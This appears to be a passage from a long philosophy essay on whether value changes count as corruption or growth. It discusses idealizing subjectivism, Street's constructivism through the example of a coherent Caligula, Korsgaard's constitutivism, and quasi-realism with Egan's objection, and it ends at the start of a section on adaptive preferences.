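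Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and allow or forbid it. In Rawls's terms, the extrapolation would then be like a trial rather than a fair bet. But Yudkowsky hesitates to give people in the present a veto over the future. An American abolitionist in 1800 who could see the year 2000 might be delighted that slavery was gone, but so disgusted by interracial marriage that he had second thoughts about abolition.

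None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because he doesn't offer his proposal as a definition of what is good. He says that a coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority", and that someone who disagrees with it has no obligation to change her mind. Following it may be a fair way to make decisions for billions of people even if it doesn't make those decisions right. Idealizing subjectivists need something stronger, because they want the improved self's verdict to make it true or false that the novel would corrupt the altruist.

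### Convergence, tolerance and choice

Idealizing subjectivists can hope that the choice of procedure makes no difference. Perhaps people who read enough books end up with the same values, whatever the reading order. Ruth and Maud are imaginary, and nobody has tested this on real people with unlimited time. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical question and, in a reply to a reader, guesses that the result would depend a fair amount on where a person starts.

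Even if everyone did converge, this might not be reassuring. Suppose every route to full information passes through the novel, or something like it, and everyone who reads it becomes an egoist. Idealizing subjectivists would then have to say that egoism is right for everyone, and they couldn't call the novel a trap. They would know that the result didn't depend on the choice of procedure, but they wouldn't know whether any of the procedures had improved anyone.

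One argument for betting on convergence is that if the procedures converge, you lose something by sticking to your present convictions, and if they don't, you lose nothing by betting, because no outcome is better than another. Gloor (2020), in *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, accepts this kind of argument only for people who don't yet have firm moral convictions. The altruist does have them, so she could lose a great deal. If the procedures don't converge, she will have given up something she thinks worth fighting for because of the order in which she happened to read some books.

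Another reply is to accept some indeterminacy. Some men are bald, even though we can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, Carlsmith's possible improved selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he thinks none of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. So he would be making a mistake if he spent his life on either. Subjectivists can still call many changes corruption, since few procedures that anyone would seriously propose would leave the man with the dishonest newspaper hating his neighbours. But reasonable procedures may give different results for the novel, and then there may be no fact about whether it gives its readers insight or corrupts them.

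This seems right about many cases, and people who call changes growth or corruption can probably accept some borderline ones. But it relies on separating the plausible improved selves from the others. With enough rewiring, we could produce a version of Carlsmith who loves eating bricks. We leave him out because we think the rewiring damaged him. To explain why it did, we again have to say that some procedures are better than others.

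Carlsmith himself thinks the agent has to decide. He thinks idealizing subjectivists often treat their improved selves much as realists treat moral facts, as something already there to discover and obey. He shows that this can lead to a loop. Suppose you believe that you should do whatever you would do with full information, and then you get full information. Now you should do whatever you would do, but what you would do is try to do what you should. You can escape the loop by making a choice, and Carlsmith thinks people have to make such choices throughout their reflection, not only at the end.

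Carlsmith therefore treats improved selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere, has unlimited patience and sees other people's lives vividly. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen, but he wouldn't have to obey. A friend was distressed to think that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, along with whatever parts of himself would lead to it.

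On this view, the altruist can refuse to read the novel without ignoring any fact about what she really values. She can also choose to read it. Gloor adds that she can't avoid the decision by leaving it to a process of reflection, because she would then be making herself someone who trusts that process more than her moral intuitions.

This may be the most candid position for an anti-realist, but it limits what she can say about corruption. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how a choice that follows no standard can be more than arbitrary, and such choices still feel to him like ones he could get wrong. Suppose the altruist decides that egoism would corrupt her and refuses to read the novel. Years later she reads it without recognising it and decides that it changed her for the better. Both decisions are hers, and Carlsmith's view gives neither authority over the other, so her friends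 can't tell from either one whether the novel corrupted her.

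## The coherent Caligula: a cruel agent whose own standards condemn nothing

The altruist hesitates over the novel because she cares about several things that conflict. In *Morality as consistency in living*, an article on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Gibbard (1999) imagines someone without such conflicts. Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor reputed to be a sadist, aims only to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, makes no errors of logic and wants nothing that would count against his cruelty.

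To make this a case of value change, suppose that Caligula was mildly kind as a boy. Seeing someone beat a slave upset him a little, and he sometimes gave money to beggars. Over the years he stopped minding other people's pain and came to value it for its own sake. Nobody lied to him or drugged him. He remembers his boyhood accurately, and he approves of what he has become and how it happened.

Most people would say the coherent Caligula was corrupted. But more information won't change his mind, though it would change the mind of the man with the dishonest newspaper, and the change in his values violated none of his current standards for changing one's mind. An own-standards theorist can only appeal to standards Caligula gave up long ago.

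### How reasons follow from what someone values

Sharon Street, in papers published between 2008 and 2010, defends a constructivism that accepts much of this. She thinks things are valuable ultimately because we value them, and she rejects realism partly because of how evolution has shaped our values. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the view using Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. Both come across a plant that is poisonous, though neither knows it. On Street's view, the first has a reason not to eat the plant and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither is wrong to value what it does, because it has no other values that could count against that one.

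People value many things at once, so their values can count against each other. On Street's 2008 definition, a consideration is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgements about reasons. As Guardo observes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, this is a subjectivist view. We can write it like this, where $J$ is the person's other judgements about reasons and $F$ is all the facts that aren't about value:

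$$X \text{ is a reason for her to do } Y \iff \text{this follows from } J \text{ and } F$$

Street has to say what "follows" means without assuming that some values are better than others, so she can't, for example, have a rule that only kind values give people reasons. She answers that some rules are part of what it is to value anything. In Greif's illustration, Joe says he absolutely must be home before midnight. He knows that the last train is his only way of getting there, but says he has no reason to catch it. Street would say that Joe isn't really judging that he must get home, just as someone with no children isn't really a parent. She wouldn't say that he has made a bad judgement about his reasons.

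A person's reasons follow from her values whether or not she works them out, so she can be wrong about what they are. She may have a fact wrong, as the first organism would if it ate the plant, or one of her values may fail when judged by the others. Caligula makes neither mistake. His aim and the facts imply that he has reason to torture people, and nothing else he values gives him a reason to stop. Street accepts this kind of result. She holds that if we had come into the world with radically different values, our reasons would have been radically different too.

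### What the boy had reason to do

On Street's theory, there is more to criticize in how Caligula became cruel than in the man he is now. Suppose that the boy began going to executions because his friends did, and that this slowly hardened him, though he didn't foresee it. If he valued kindness, and nothing he valued more conflicted with it, he had a reason to stay away. That reason followed from his valuing kindness and from the facts about what executions would do to him. Parfit's Russian could call his change corruption in advance because he foresaw it, but on Street's view the boy's change can be bad by his own standards even though he never thought about it.

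But it matters that he was only *mildly* kind. Greif discusses a smoker who values both his long-term health and the pleasure of smoking. If we start from his health, he should give up smoking, but if we start from the pleasure, he should give up on long-term health. The order affects the result, as it did for Ruth and Maud. Street says we should start with the judgements a person holds most strongly, because they are more fully that person's own, so if the smoker cares more about his health, his attachment to smoking is the mistake.

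Now suppose the sight of a beaten slave upset the young Caligula a little, but having people in his power thrilled him much more. If we start from what he valued most, his kindness was the mistake, and he corrected it when he stopped being kind. Under Street's theory, his change would then seem to be an improvement by the boy's own standards.

Street might say that a boy's values are too unsettled for a verdict like this, but Greif objects to the rule itself. If the smoker starts from the value he holds less strongly, he may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing something. So this rule doesn't seem to be part of what valuing is, though the rule about Joe's train may be. Street would have to defend it as a claim about how people *ought* to resolve conflicts between their values, and her theory aims to avoid independent claims of that kind. If she gives up the rule, she may have no verdict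 on a boy who is both kind and cruel.

Greif also objects that constructivism doesn't let us evaluate a person's distant past and future selves. This seems too strong if it means that neither self can judge the other, since the boy can condemn the emperor and the emperor can despise the boy. But the definition doesn't specify whether $J$ should contain the boy's values or the emperor's when we ask if the change was corruption, the same problem we had with the Russian and the heir.

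*Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019) defends a constructivism close to Street's and identifies an agent with the coherent set of her values. The boy and the emperor share hardly any values, so on a strict reading a cruel agent replaced the boy, who never became cruel himself. As with Parfit's later selves, this wouldn't show that the second agent was worse. It would also make it harder to say that anyone was corrupted, since corruption seems to require an agent who persists through the change.

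### How strange a coherent Caligula would be

Many people will think a theory must be false if it implies that Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. Street answers them in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), named after another of Parfit's characters. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, unless they will happen on a Tuesday, in which case he doesn't care about them at all. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than mild pain on any other day, though he knows the agony will be his and will hurt just as much. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational even though the man has no facts wrong, and a realist would like to say something similar about Caligula.

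Street asks us to imagine such a man in more detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that argues for a third interpretation, she distinguishes two interpretations of him. On the first, he is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. On Monday he happily books a painful operation for the next day. At midnight his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets the booking. Street points out that the man's earlier and later stages are then effectively at war, since his values change every week and on Monday he acts against the person he will be on Tuesday. This looks crazy, but the reason may be the conflict between his stages rather than his indifference.

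To remove the conflict, we could suppose that he doesn't mind agony on Tuesdays even while he is in it. When a surgeon cuts him open without an anaesthetic, he says that it hurts terribly and goes on chatting about the weather. None of us has met anyone like this. It is then much less obvious that he makes a mistake when he books his operations for Tuesdays, and some people will doubt that he is in agony at all.

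Street thinks that the same is true of other "ideally coherent eccentrics", including Caligula. The coherent Caligula wants only that other people suffer, unlike the human tyrant we picture when we hear his name, who wants people to fear him, flies into rages and perhaps loves his sister. He would rather cause a famine he will never see than watch an execution. He eats only to stay strong enough to hurt people. If a crueller man would cause more suffering as emperor, Caligula would give him the throne without regret. He would spend thirty years being gentle to everyone if that led to more suffering in the end.

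A coherent Caligula would be closer to an alien than to an ordinary cruel man. Our feeling that he must be missing something may come from real cruel people, who usually do care about things that their cruelty damages. If so, that feeling is weak evidence about him. This casts some doubt on the intuition that he has a reason to stop. It casts less doubt on our judgement that what he does is terrible, because that judgement is mainly about his victims, whose pain is like anyone else's.

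His kind boyhood also makes it harder to treat him as an alien. If he changed through small, familiar steps, he was human when he started, and it would be surprising if he had lost every trace of his old concerns. Street could use those traces to argue that he is wrong by his own standards. But if his cruelty is now much stronger than what is left of his kindness, then under her rule we start from the cruelty and count the traces as mistaken.

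### Korsgaard on what agents must value

Korsgaard thinks that there could be no coherent Caligula. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing other people. Put briefly, the argument is this:

1. Human beings can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
2. People get their reasons from how they see themselves, for example as a parent, a teacher or a citizen.
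3. They could give up almost any of these identities, but they need some identity to have reasons at all.
4. They have this need because they are human, which here means being able to reflect and to need reasons. So anyone who takes an identity to give them reasons must, if they are consistent, value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public. If my humanity gives you reasons, yours gives me reasons too.
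6. So everyone who acts for reasons must value humanity in everyone.

Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism, because it derives standards from what makes something the kind of thing it is. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula does make a mistake by his own standards, because he relies on the value of humanity whenever he acts for a reason and denies it whenever he tortures someone. We could then call his change corruption because it took him further from a value he can't consistently reject. The test would be formal, since it depends only on what acting for reasons involves, but it would have moral content.

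This would be a good answer to C. S. Lewis. It gives us a standard that applies to Caligula whatever he thinks of it, but that comes from what agents are rather than from a moral truth that would hold without agents. Barros notes that Korsgaard has called her view "procedural realism", although many philosophers count her as an anti-realist.

Street denies that so much follows from agency, and Caligula's case shows where the argument is weakest. Korsgaard imagines asking someone who is tormenting a stranger how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks he would resent it, not merely dislike it, because he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. If he claims that his humanity gives other people reasons, he has to admit that theirs gives him reasons.

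Most of us would resent being tortured, but Caligula may not. He would fight back or run away, without supposing that his torturer had any reason to stop. He understands that pain gives his victims a reason to escape, and he uses this to predict which door they will run to. Korsgaard has to show that he can't treat his victims' reasons as facts about them without adopting those reasons himself. She argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. But Caligula's reasons aren't private in the sense that only he can understand them, since his victims understand them too.

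Even if step 5 succeeds and being an agent commits Caligula to valuing humanity, Enoch has another objection. Caligula might ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does almost everything an agent does but has no such commitment. Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can get out of being an agent, and that anyone who asks for a reason to be one is already acting as one. That may be true, but being unable to stop being an agent doesn't by itself give Caligula a reason to be a good one.

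In *Not a Good Fix*, Klenk and van de Poel (2023) raise a different difficulty, about whether constitutivism can explain disagreement and change. They mainly criticise Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, which covers good things of every kind. Thomson thinks what a toaster is determines what makes it good, so one that always burns the toast is bad. She also thinks that if we know what a kind of thing is, we know what makes it good.

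The main example is the Junkers G.38, a large airliner that people in the 1930s thought excellent. Today we would call it bad because it was deafening and held only 34 passengers. But on Thomson's view, two people who both know what an airliner is can't disagree about the standards for a good one. If someone in 1933 calls the G.38 good and someone today calls it bad, they must be comparing it with different aircraft. Their claims then don't contradict each other, so Thomson's view explains the disagreement away.

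Thomson also has trouble explaining how standards change. We now expect a good airliner to do little damage to the environment, which nobody expected in the 1930s. The standard for airliners seems to have changed, but if the kind fixes the standard, a new standard means a new kind. Klenk and van de Poel conclude that she can at best explain how a new value appears, not how an old one changes.

They leave open whether this criticism applies to other constitutivists, and most of it seems to do Korsgaard little harm in Caligula's case. She can reject Thomson's claim that knowing a kind means knowing its standards, because she thinks people can be agents all their lives without noticing what agency commits them to. She can therefore say that Caligula really disagrees with us and is wrong. Also, by "value change" Klenk and van de Poel mean a change in what is actually valuable, whereas Caligula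 changed in what he cares about. To call his change corruption, Korsgaard needs a standard that stays the same while he changes, even though a fixed standard is a problem for Thomson's account of aircraft.

### Whether Caligula is corrupt whatever he approves

A realist thinks that Caligula is corrupt because torturing people is bad, and that his approval of torture is part of what is wrong with him, so she doesn't need to show that he contradicts himself. She can also point out that an own-standards theory ranks cases of corruption in the wrong order. Suppose that at thirty Caligula still strongly dislikes hurting children, and much of what he does is wrong by his own standards. At forty he loses this last scruple, and nothing he does is wrong by his own standards any more. Most of us would say that he has become more corrupt, but the own-standards theorist no longer has any grounds for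 criticizing him.

A constructivist can accept that Caligula makes no mistake by his own standards and still deny that we have to tolerate him. A senator who values the lives of Roman citizens has strong reason to depose him. Her reason comes from her own values and the facts about what he is doing, so it doesn't depend on his agreement. She can also truthfully call him cruel and monstrous. Bernard Williams made a similar point about a man who treats his wife badly and cares about nothing that would give him a reason to treat her better. We can still say that he is selfish and brutal, and that it would be better if he were nicer to her.

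Constructivism does not leave us defenceless against Caligula. A realist has no better way to stop him, since he would be as unmoved by her moral facts as by the senator's values. But the constructivist gives up the claim that he had a reason to act differently, and that may matter for blame. We can resist him without blaming him, but if he never had any reason to spare his victims, it is harder to say what we blame him for. The constructivist can perhaps blame him for the steps he took when he was still kind, if his kindness gave him a reason not to take them.

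Another question is whether the senator and Caligula disagree. If "he should stop" means that he should stop by the speaker's own standards, then she makes a claim about her standards, he denies one about his, and they don't contradict each other. Barros thinks a constructivist can avoid this by adopting non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, the senator asserts the same claim that Caligula denies, but its truth depends on the speaker's standpoint, so both speak truly.

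This gives them a single claim to accept or reject, but that may not be enough for them to disagree. Some philosophers think "Caligula is asleep" expresses the same claim whenever anyone says it, and that the claim is true at midnight and false at noon. If a guard accepts it at midnight and a cook rejects it at noon, they don't disagree. The senator and Caligula are in conflict, because she wants the torture to stop and he wants it to go on. But when she adds that the boy was better than the man he became, and Caligula says the boy was worse, the constructivist has to say neither is mistaken.

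## The belief that survives every improvement: judging change by the judge's own standards

The senator thinks Caligula is mistaken when he says he has improved since boyhood, but constructivism doesn't let her say so. Quasi-realists think she can sincerely say he is mistaken without supposing that she is describing a moral fact independent of anyone's attitudes.

Quasi-realists are expressivists. For example, in *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) says that when he calls torture wrong, he expresses his unwillingness to accept any moral code for his community that permits it. Early expressivists such as Ayer concluded that moral sentences are neither true nor false. In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) explains how Simon Blackburn set out in 1984 to avoid this conclusion. Blackburn thought that ordinary moral talk works well as it is, and that expressivists should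 be able to join in sincerely.

Quasi-realists work up to saying much of what realists say in small steps. Suppose "slavery is wrong" expresses disapproval of slavery. Adding "and that's true" only repeats the claim, so "it is true that slavery is wrong" expresses the same disapproval, as does "it is a fact that slavery is wrong". Finally, "slavery would be wrong even if we all approved of it" expresses disapproval of slavery in every situation, including those in which everyone approves of it. The two views still differ in where they begin. According to Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, realists typically start with moral states of affairs and explain moral judgements as representing them, while quasi-realists start with the psychology of the people who make the judgements.

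We can try this on the abolitionist's son, who came to accept slavery without violating his own standards for changing his mind. Suppose he has a sister, Abigail, who still thinks slavery is an abomination. When she says he has been corrupted, she expresses her opposition to slavery and to his coming to accept it. She doesn't need to find a mistake in his reasoning or show that some part of him agrees with her.

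On the quasi-realist view, Abigail and he disagree in that she is against slavery and he isn't. She means more than that he is worse *by her standards*, which he could accept. She therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table at the start, as an anti-realist who judges a change by its content.

Abigail can judge her own future in the same way. She worries that she might read the same books and come to agree with her brother. She disapproves of slavery wherever it exists and whoever defends it, even if the defender is her future self. If she does change, she may say at sixty, just as sincerely, that she has grown. The quasi-realist doesn't have to say that both Abigails are right, because calling the older one right would mean agreeing with her about slavery. The younger Abigail doesn't agree with her, and presumably neither do we.

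### Inspecting the boat from on board

It is harder to explain how Abigail could doubt herself. If I want the cat to be on the mat and it isn't, I am disappointed, but I haven't made a mistake. If moral judgements are more like wants than beliefs, what is Abigail thinking when she thinks one of her judgements might be wrong? She can say that her judgement that slavery is wrong is mistaken if and only if slavery isn't wrong. That is true, but it doesn't explain what state of mind she is in when she doubts it.

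Blackburn answered in *Ruling Passions* (1998), in a passage that nearly everyone in this debate quotes. He admires qualities such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence in people who make moral judgements. He knows that other people sometimes form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that this couldn't happen to him. So when he worries that one of his moral views is mistaken, he worries that some improvement in these qualities would lead him to give it up.

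He says he checks by standing on one part of the boat and inspecting the others. The image comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors who have to repair their ship at sea and can never take it apart in a dry dock. Suppose Abigail also believes that nobody may use violence, even to free enslaved people. She begins to wonder whether she finds this easy to believe only because she has never seen a plantation. In asking this, she relies on her respect for first-hand knowledge to examine her pacifism. She might examine that respect another day, but she would have to rely on something else to do it.

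Blackburn is describing what it is like to doubt one's own opinion. His account sounds like idealizing subjectivism, but he isn't saying that an improved Abigail's opinion would *make* violence right or wrong. What makes violence wrong, if it is wrong, is a moral question, and a quasi-realist will probably answer it by pointing to the people it hurts.

Abigail's idea of what counts as an improvement may change along with everything else. Bex-Priestley pictures a hall of imaginary observers, arranged by how informed and sensitive they are. I may most admire an observer called Irene, but Irene may think she should be more like Jon. If I trust Irene, it seems I should aim to be like Jon instead. Repeating this step might lead me to Edna, who is content as she is, or it might go on forever or in a circle. Two people who begin in different places might also end up with different observers.

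So we need to know by whose standards a change counts as an improvement. Ridge distinguishes the standards Abigail has now, those she would have at the end, and those she would have at each step. We had the same three options when scoring Bob's interest in conspiracy theories. Ridge prefers the standards at each step, because Abigail has no rational way to abandon a belief if no series of steps that she would approve of as she took them could lead her to give it up. This choice creates a problem if we also use it to say which beliefs are mistaken. Abigail might come to accept slavery through a long series of small steps, each of which she approved at the time. Her opposition to slavery would then count as a mistake, although today she would call the whole series a slow corruption.

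### Egan's objection

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued in 2007 that Blackburn's account fits most of our doubts about ourselves but fails for one kind. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead them to give it up. The objection then goes like this:

1. Other people can have moral beliefs that are stable and mistaken.
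2. On Blackburn's account, my own moral belief is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to give it up.
3. If my belief is stable, no improving change would lead me to give it up.
4. So none of my stable moral beliefs can be mistaken, and I can know this without examining any of them.
5. So I am immune to a kind of error that other people can make.
6. It would be smug to think so.

Ridge notes that every other quasi-realist can reason the same way and claim the same immunity, so nobody is supposed to be special. Abigail's case differs from other people's because she measures her own stability by a sense of improvement she shares, and theirs by one she may reject.

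The immunity also doesn't show that Abigail is right about pacifism, because she doesn't know whether her pacifism is stable. As Lenman says, this uncertainty goes some way towards keeping her humble. But she does know that if she is wrong, she could correct the error through changes she would be willing to make, which she can't know about everyone else.

This matters most for someone whose sense of improvement has been corrupted. Suppose Abigail's cousin Silas grew up among slaveholders who taught him that sympathy is a weakness sensible people outgrow. He accepts slavery, and when he feels sorry for someone his family has enslaved, he regards this as a lapse and tries to become harder. He also wants to be better informed, but when he learns about other people's suffering, he gives it no weight. Suppose his belief in slavery is now stable, so that every change he would call an improvement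 leaves it in place.

Abigail can say that Silas is wrong and that his standards for correcting himself are part of the trouble. If Silas is a quasi-realist, he can suspect that he has misread a book or is still too soft-hearted. But he can't think that he is wrong about slavery in a way that no change he would welcome could correct, although this is what has happened to him. Abigail can't think this about herself either, and if her upbringing had corrupted her as thoroughly, she would feel just as confident as she does now.

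Egan's objection concerns someone who has no sound beliefs left to rely on, but most corruption isn't so thorough. If Silas still believed in hearing the other side, that belief could lead him to listen to people who had escaped from slavery and begin to question his contempt for sympathy.

### Real and apparent improvements

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan conflates two claims. One is that a belief is true if nothing I *would recognise* as an improvement would undermine it, and the other is that it is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only the second. Silas's belief survives every change he would recognise as an improvement, but more sympathy really would be an improvement, and it might well undermine his belief. So Silas's belief can be stable in Egan's sense and still be mistaken, and the same ought to be true of mine.

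This is a fair criticism of Egan's wording, but Ridge and Lenman both think it doesn't remove the problem. According to Bex-Priestley, Sebastian Köhler explained why in 2015. A quasi-realist has to say what state of mind someone is in when she thinks "my belief is stable, but it might be mistaken". On an expressivist view, to judge that a change is an improvement is to approve of it. So when Abigail thinks about which changes really are improvements, she thinks of the ones she approves of, which are also the ones she regards as improvements. To think that her belief is stable but might be mistaken, she would have to believe both that it survives all of these changes and that it might not survive some of them. She can easily separate the changes that really are improvements from the ones Silas regards as improvements, because she doesn't approve of what he approves of.

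Blackburn might object that Köhler assumes what he needs to prove. But as Ridge says, quasi-realists have undertaken to earn the right to talk like realists, so they have to do the explaining.

### The pen that might not fall

Ridge tries to explain how a stable belief could still be mistaken, using the distinction between what *would* happen and what *could*. I am very confident that my pen would fall if I dropped it, but I haven't ruled out every alternative, such as a fairy catching it. Similarly, Ridge believes that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, and thinks that no improvement he would actually go through would change his mind, but he may lack the imagination to see what could.

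The objection might be strengthened by supposing that an expressivist is *completely certain* the belief is stable. Ridge agrees that she then couldn't coherently think she was mistaken, but he says that her smugness comes from that certainty and not from expressivism. He can't be so certain even about pleasure, because several very capable philosophers have argued that nothing is good at all. His solution also assumes that expressivists can explain what it is to be more or less confident of a moral judgement. He admits that this is a substantial assumption and leaves it for another occasion.

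Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, finds a gap in this reply. Write $S$ for "my belief is stable", $M$ for "my belief is mistaken" and $\Diamond$ for "it could be that". Ridge has made sense of the first of these thoughts, but Egan was asking about the second:

$$S \wedge \Diamond M \qquad\qquad \Diamond\,(S \wedge M)$$

We can believe that the pen would fall and that it could fail to fall, but not that it could do both at once. On Ridge's account, any possibility in which my belief is mistaken is one in which some improvement overturns it, so the belief isn't stable there. There is still no possibility, then, in which my belief is both stable and mistaken, though there are plenty in which Silas's is both.

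Bex-Priestley reaches the same result with a different argument. He agrees that nobody should be certain that any of their own beliefs is stable, but a person can still ask what would follow if one were. An expressivist has to accept that, necessarily, if her judgement is stable, then it is true, which no realist would accept about her own judgement.

Ridge does have a good answer about the future. Suppose Abigail imagines that at sixty she will believe slavery is just, and that nothing could change her mind. By the standards she has today, her older self is dogmatic and wrong. Bex-Priestley agrees that we have to check our past and future selves for this kind of error just as we check other people. Only the present self has the immunity. So Abigail can fear corruption and take precautions against it. But if the precautions fail, her sixty-year-old self will have the immunity.

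### Whether the immunity is objectionable

Some philosophers accept the asymmetry but deny that it does any harm. Lenman thinks smugness is a vice of people in conversation. We need to talk because we disagree and have to live together, and a good participant avoids both smugness and a craven lack of confidence. She also doesn't ask others to be more open to persuasion than she is. A quasi-realist can follow this rule as well as anyone. Lenman adds that when we argue with someone, we normally presuppose that argument could bring us to agree, so we aren't treating the other person as cut off from the truth.

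He admits he is "pretty smug" about the wrongness of torture and rape and doesn't think this is a fault. He also remembers that many people in history were just as sure of moral beliefs he rejects.

As an example of people we could never persuade, Lenman imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morality is alien and perhaps rather horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong. In his view they are just very different, and if we find what they do horrible, it is in the way we find cancer or an earthquake horrible. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the Others came to Earth. We would then have to live with them, and it would matter who was right. Lenman's view is also awkward for anyone who wants to talk about corruption. If the Others had once been like us and had gradually come to love cruelty, we would surely want to say that something had gone wrong with them,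 even though we could no longer persuade them of it.

Bex-Priestley is willing to say that unreachable people can be wrong. To avoid the asymmetry, he could hope that everyone's improvements eventually lead to the same place, or say that those who end up elsewhere are right in their own way. But he thinks a settled torturer is possible, and he can't bring himself to say that such a person is right. So he accepts that he knows in advance that he isn't cut off from the moral truth, but has to meet other people to find out whether they are. He hasn't yet met anyone he believes is cut off. He can still doubt any particular belief, even his most cherished, and learn from people who are better at ethics than he is. Egan thought quasi-realists would have to revise how we ordinarily think about morality, but Bex-Priestley says he will carry on exactly as before.

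He even counts the immunity as an advantage. A realist who meets a settled torturer has to explain why she thinks her own faculties detect the moral facts and his don't. The expressivist can reply that she can't coherently think of herself as a hopeless inquirer. But Silas can make the same reply. Bex-Priestley would answer that I am a decent inquirer because of certain features I have, not because I am me, and that Silas lacks those features. We would agree, but Silas has his own list of features, with hardness first.

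### Sharing the immunity with other people

Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is partly right. If I am better informed and more sensitive than you, I have some reason to think you might be making a kind of error that I'm not. But if even I think your outlook is no worse than mine, my only reason for favouring mine would be that it is mine.

His solution begins with a definition. Let $x >_y y$ mean that outlook $x$ is better than outlook $y$ by $y$'s own standards. An outlook $x$ is *accessible* from $y$, written $x \succ y$, if we can get from $y$ to $x$ by steps that each outlook on the way would approve:

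$$x \succ y \iff x >_y y \ \text{ or } \ \exists z\,(x \succ z \ \text{ and } \ z >_y y)$$

My improvement set contains my present outlook and every outlook accessible from it. The set favours a judgement if, from every outlook in it, I can reach one where I make that judgement and would keep it through all further improvement. Defining determinate correctness by my set alone would be smug, so Gamester pools my set with those of all the outlooks that successful inquiry would lead me to accept as reasonable. A judgement is determinately correct if the pooled set favours it, and determinately incorrect if it favours the opposite judgement. If reasonable people's improvements lead to opposite answers, there is no determinate answer.

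This handles the case of Ruth and Maud well. They read the same two books in a different order and ended up disagreeing about how much strangers matter. If each book was an improvement by its reader's standards when she read it, their shared starting point doesn't favour either answer, so neither woman is determinately wrong. Gamester doubts that this would leave too many moral questions without a determinate answer, because he suspects that most disagreements, such as the one about eating meat, come from somebody's lack of information, sensitivity or coherence.

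Abigail treats Silas differently. She won't accept his outlook as reasonable, because he gives no weight to the suffering of the people his family has enslaved, and she doesn't expect further reflection to change her mind. She therefore leaves his improvements out of the pool, and he can be determinately wrong. Gamester says that which outlooks are reasonable is itself a moral or otherwise normative question, so Abigail is relying on her values when she excludes him. If Silas applied the same theory, he would exclude her, and he would be using his corrupted sense of improvement to decide whom to consult about whether it was corrupted.

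Gamester also accepts that my own improvement set can't favour a determinately incorrect judgement. He suggests that if I insist on imagining that it does, I am imagining that expressivism is false and that there are independent moral facts which my best efforts might miss. This lets a quasi-realist entertain the thought, but it is a strange account of the thought, because someone who fears that her upbringing ruined her judgement doesn't seem to be worrying about metaethics.

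### Whether the judge needs a correct standard

Abigail relies on a standard she takes to be correct when she calls her brother's change corruption. The standard is substantive, since it condemns what he came to accept. She can agree with C. S. Lewis that it must hold whatever anyone thinks, because she believes that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought. But a quasi-realist takes this to be another moral judgement, which expresses an attitude of hers. So she can accept the words of step 6 without accepting the realism that Lewis drew from them.

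A realist may suspect that quasi-realists who say everything realists say either have become realists or don't mean it. Sharon Street presses this worry, arguing that quasi-realists who talk of mind-independent moral truths face the same question as realists about why attitudes shaped by evolution should match those truths. Lenman reports Gibbard's answer, that the quasi-realist has standards for when to trust a moral judgement but doesn't treat such judgements as readings of facts separate from us, the way a thermometer reads the temperature. Bex-Priestley thinks Egan's objection helps to show where the two views differ, because the realist, unlike the expressivist, can believe that she might be wrong in ways that her own standards could never correct.

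This difference hardly affects our ordinary judgements about corruption. Without realism, Abigail can still condemn her brother, Silas, a whole society that approves of slavery, and the woman she may become. She only has to give up the thought that her entire present outlook, including every improvement she would ever welcome, might be corrupt.

A realist Silas could have that thought, but it is hard to see how he could use it. Unless he had some other way to detect moral facts, he would have to test his sense of improvement by using that same sense. Suppose the thought frightened him into listening to the people his family had enslaved, and he changed his mind about slavery. Then he would have regarded listening as an improvement, and his belief wouldn't have been stable. If it is stable, he could have the thought repeatedly and still believe in slavery. Egan could reply that the thought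 would still be true, and that a theory on which Silas can't coherently think it leaves out something about his situation.

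## Women who accept their restriction: whether a fair procedure can detect distorted values

If Silas had listened to the people his family enslaved, they could have told him what was wrong with slavery. But sometimes the people who live under a restriction approve of it too. In an imaginary town, only men may own property, practise medicine or stay at school after the age of ten, and nobody objects, including the women. As a small girl, Marta wanted to be a doctor. At thirty she nurses her neighbours well, but she thinks medicine is unsuitable for a woman, and she is content to keep house. Her sister Greta is content too, and never wanted anything else.

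Many of us will suspect that the town has distorted both sisters' values. We could condemn the restriction by our own standards, as Abigail condemns slavery, but the sisters might ask why our standards should count for more than theirs. We would have a better answer if we could show that something went wrong in how they formed their values.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has formed it by adjusting to restricted options. Such adjustment can't be bad in itself, because everyone's options are restricted. Tomas was a concert violinist until he injured his hand. A few years later, he loves teaching and no longer minds that he can't perform. Most of us would say he has adjusted sensibly, so we need a test that distinguishes his acceptance from the sisters'.

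### Sour grapes and sensible adjustment

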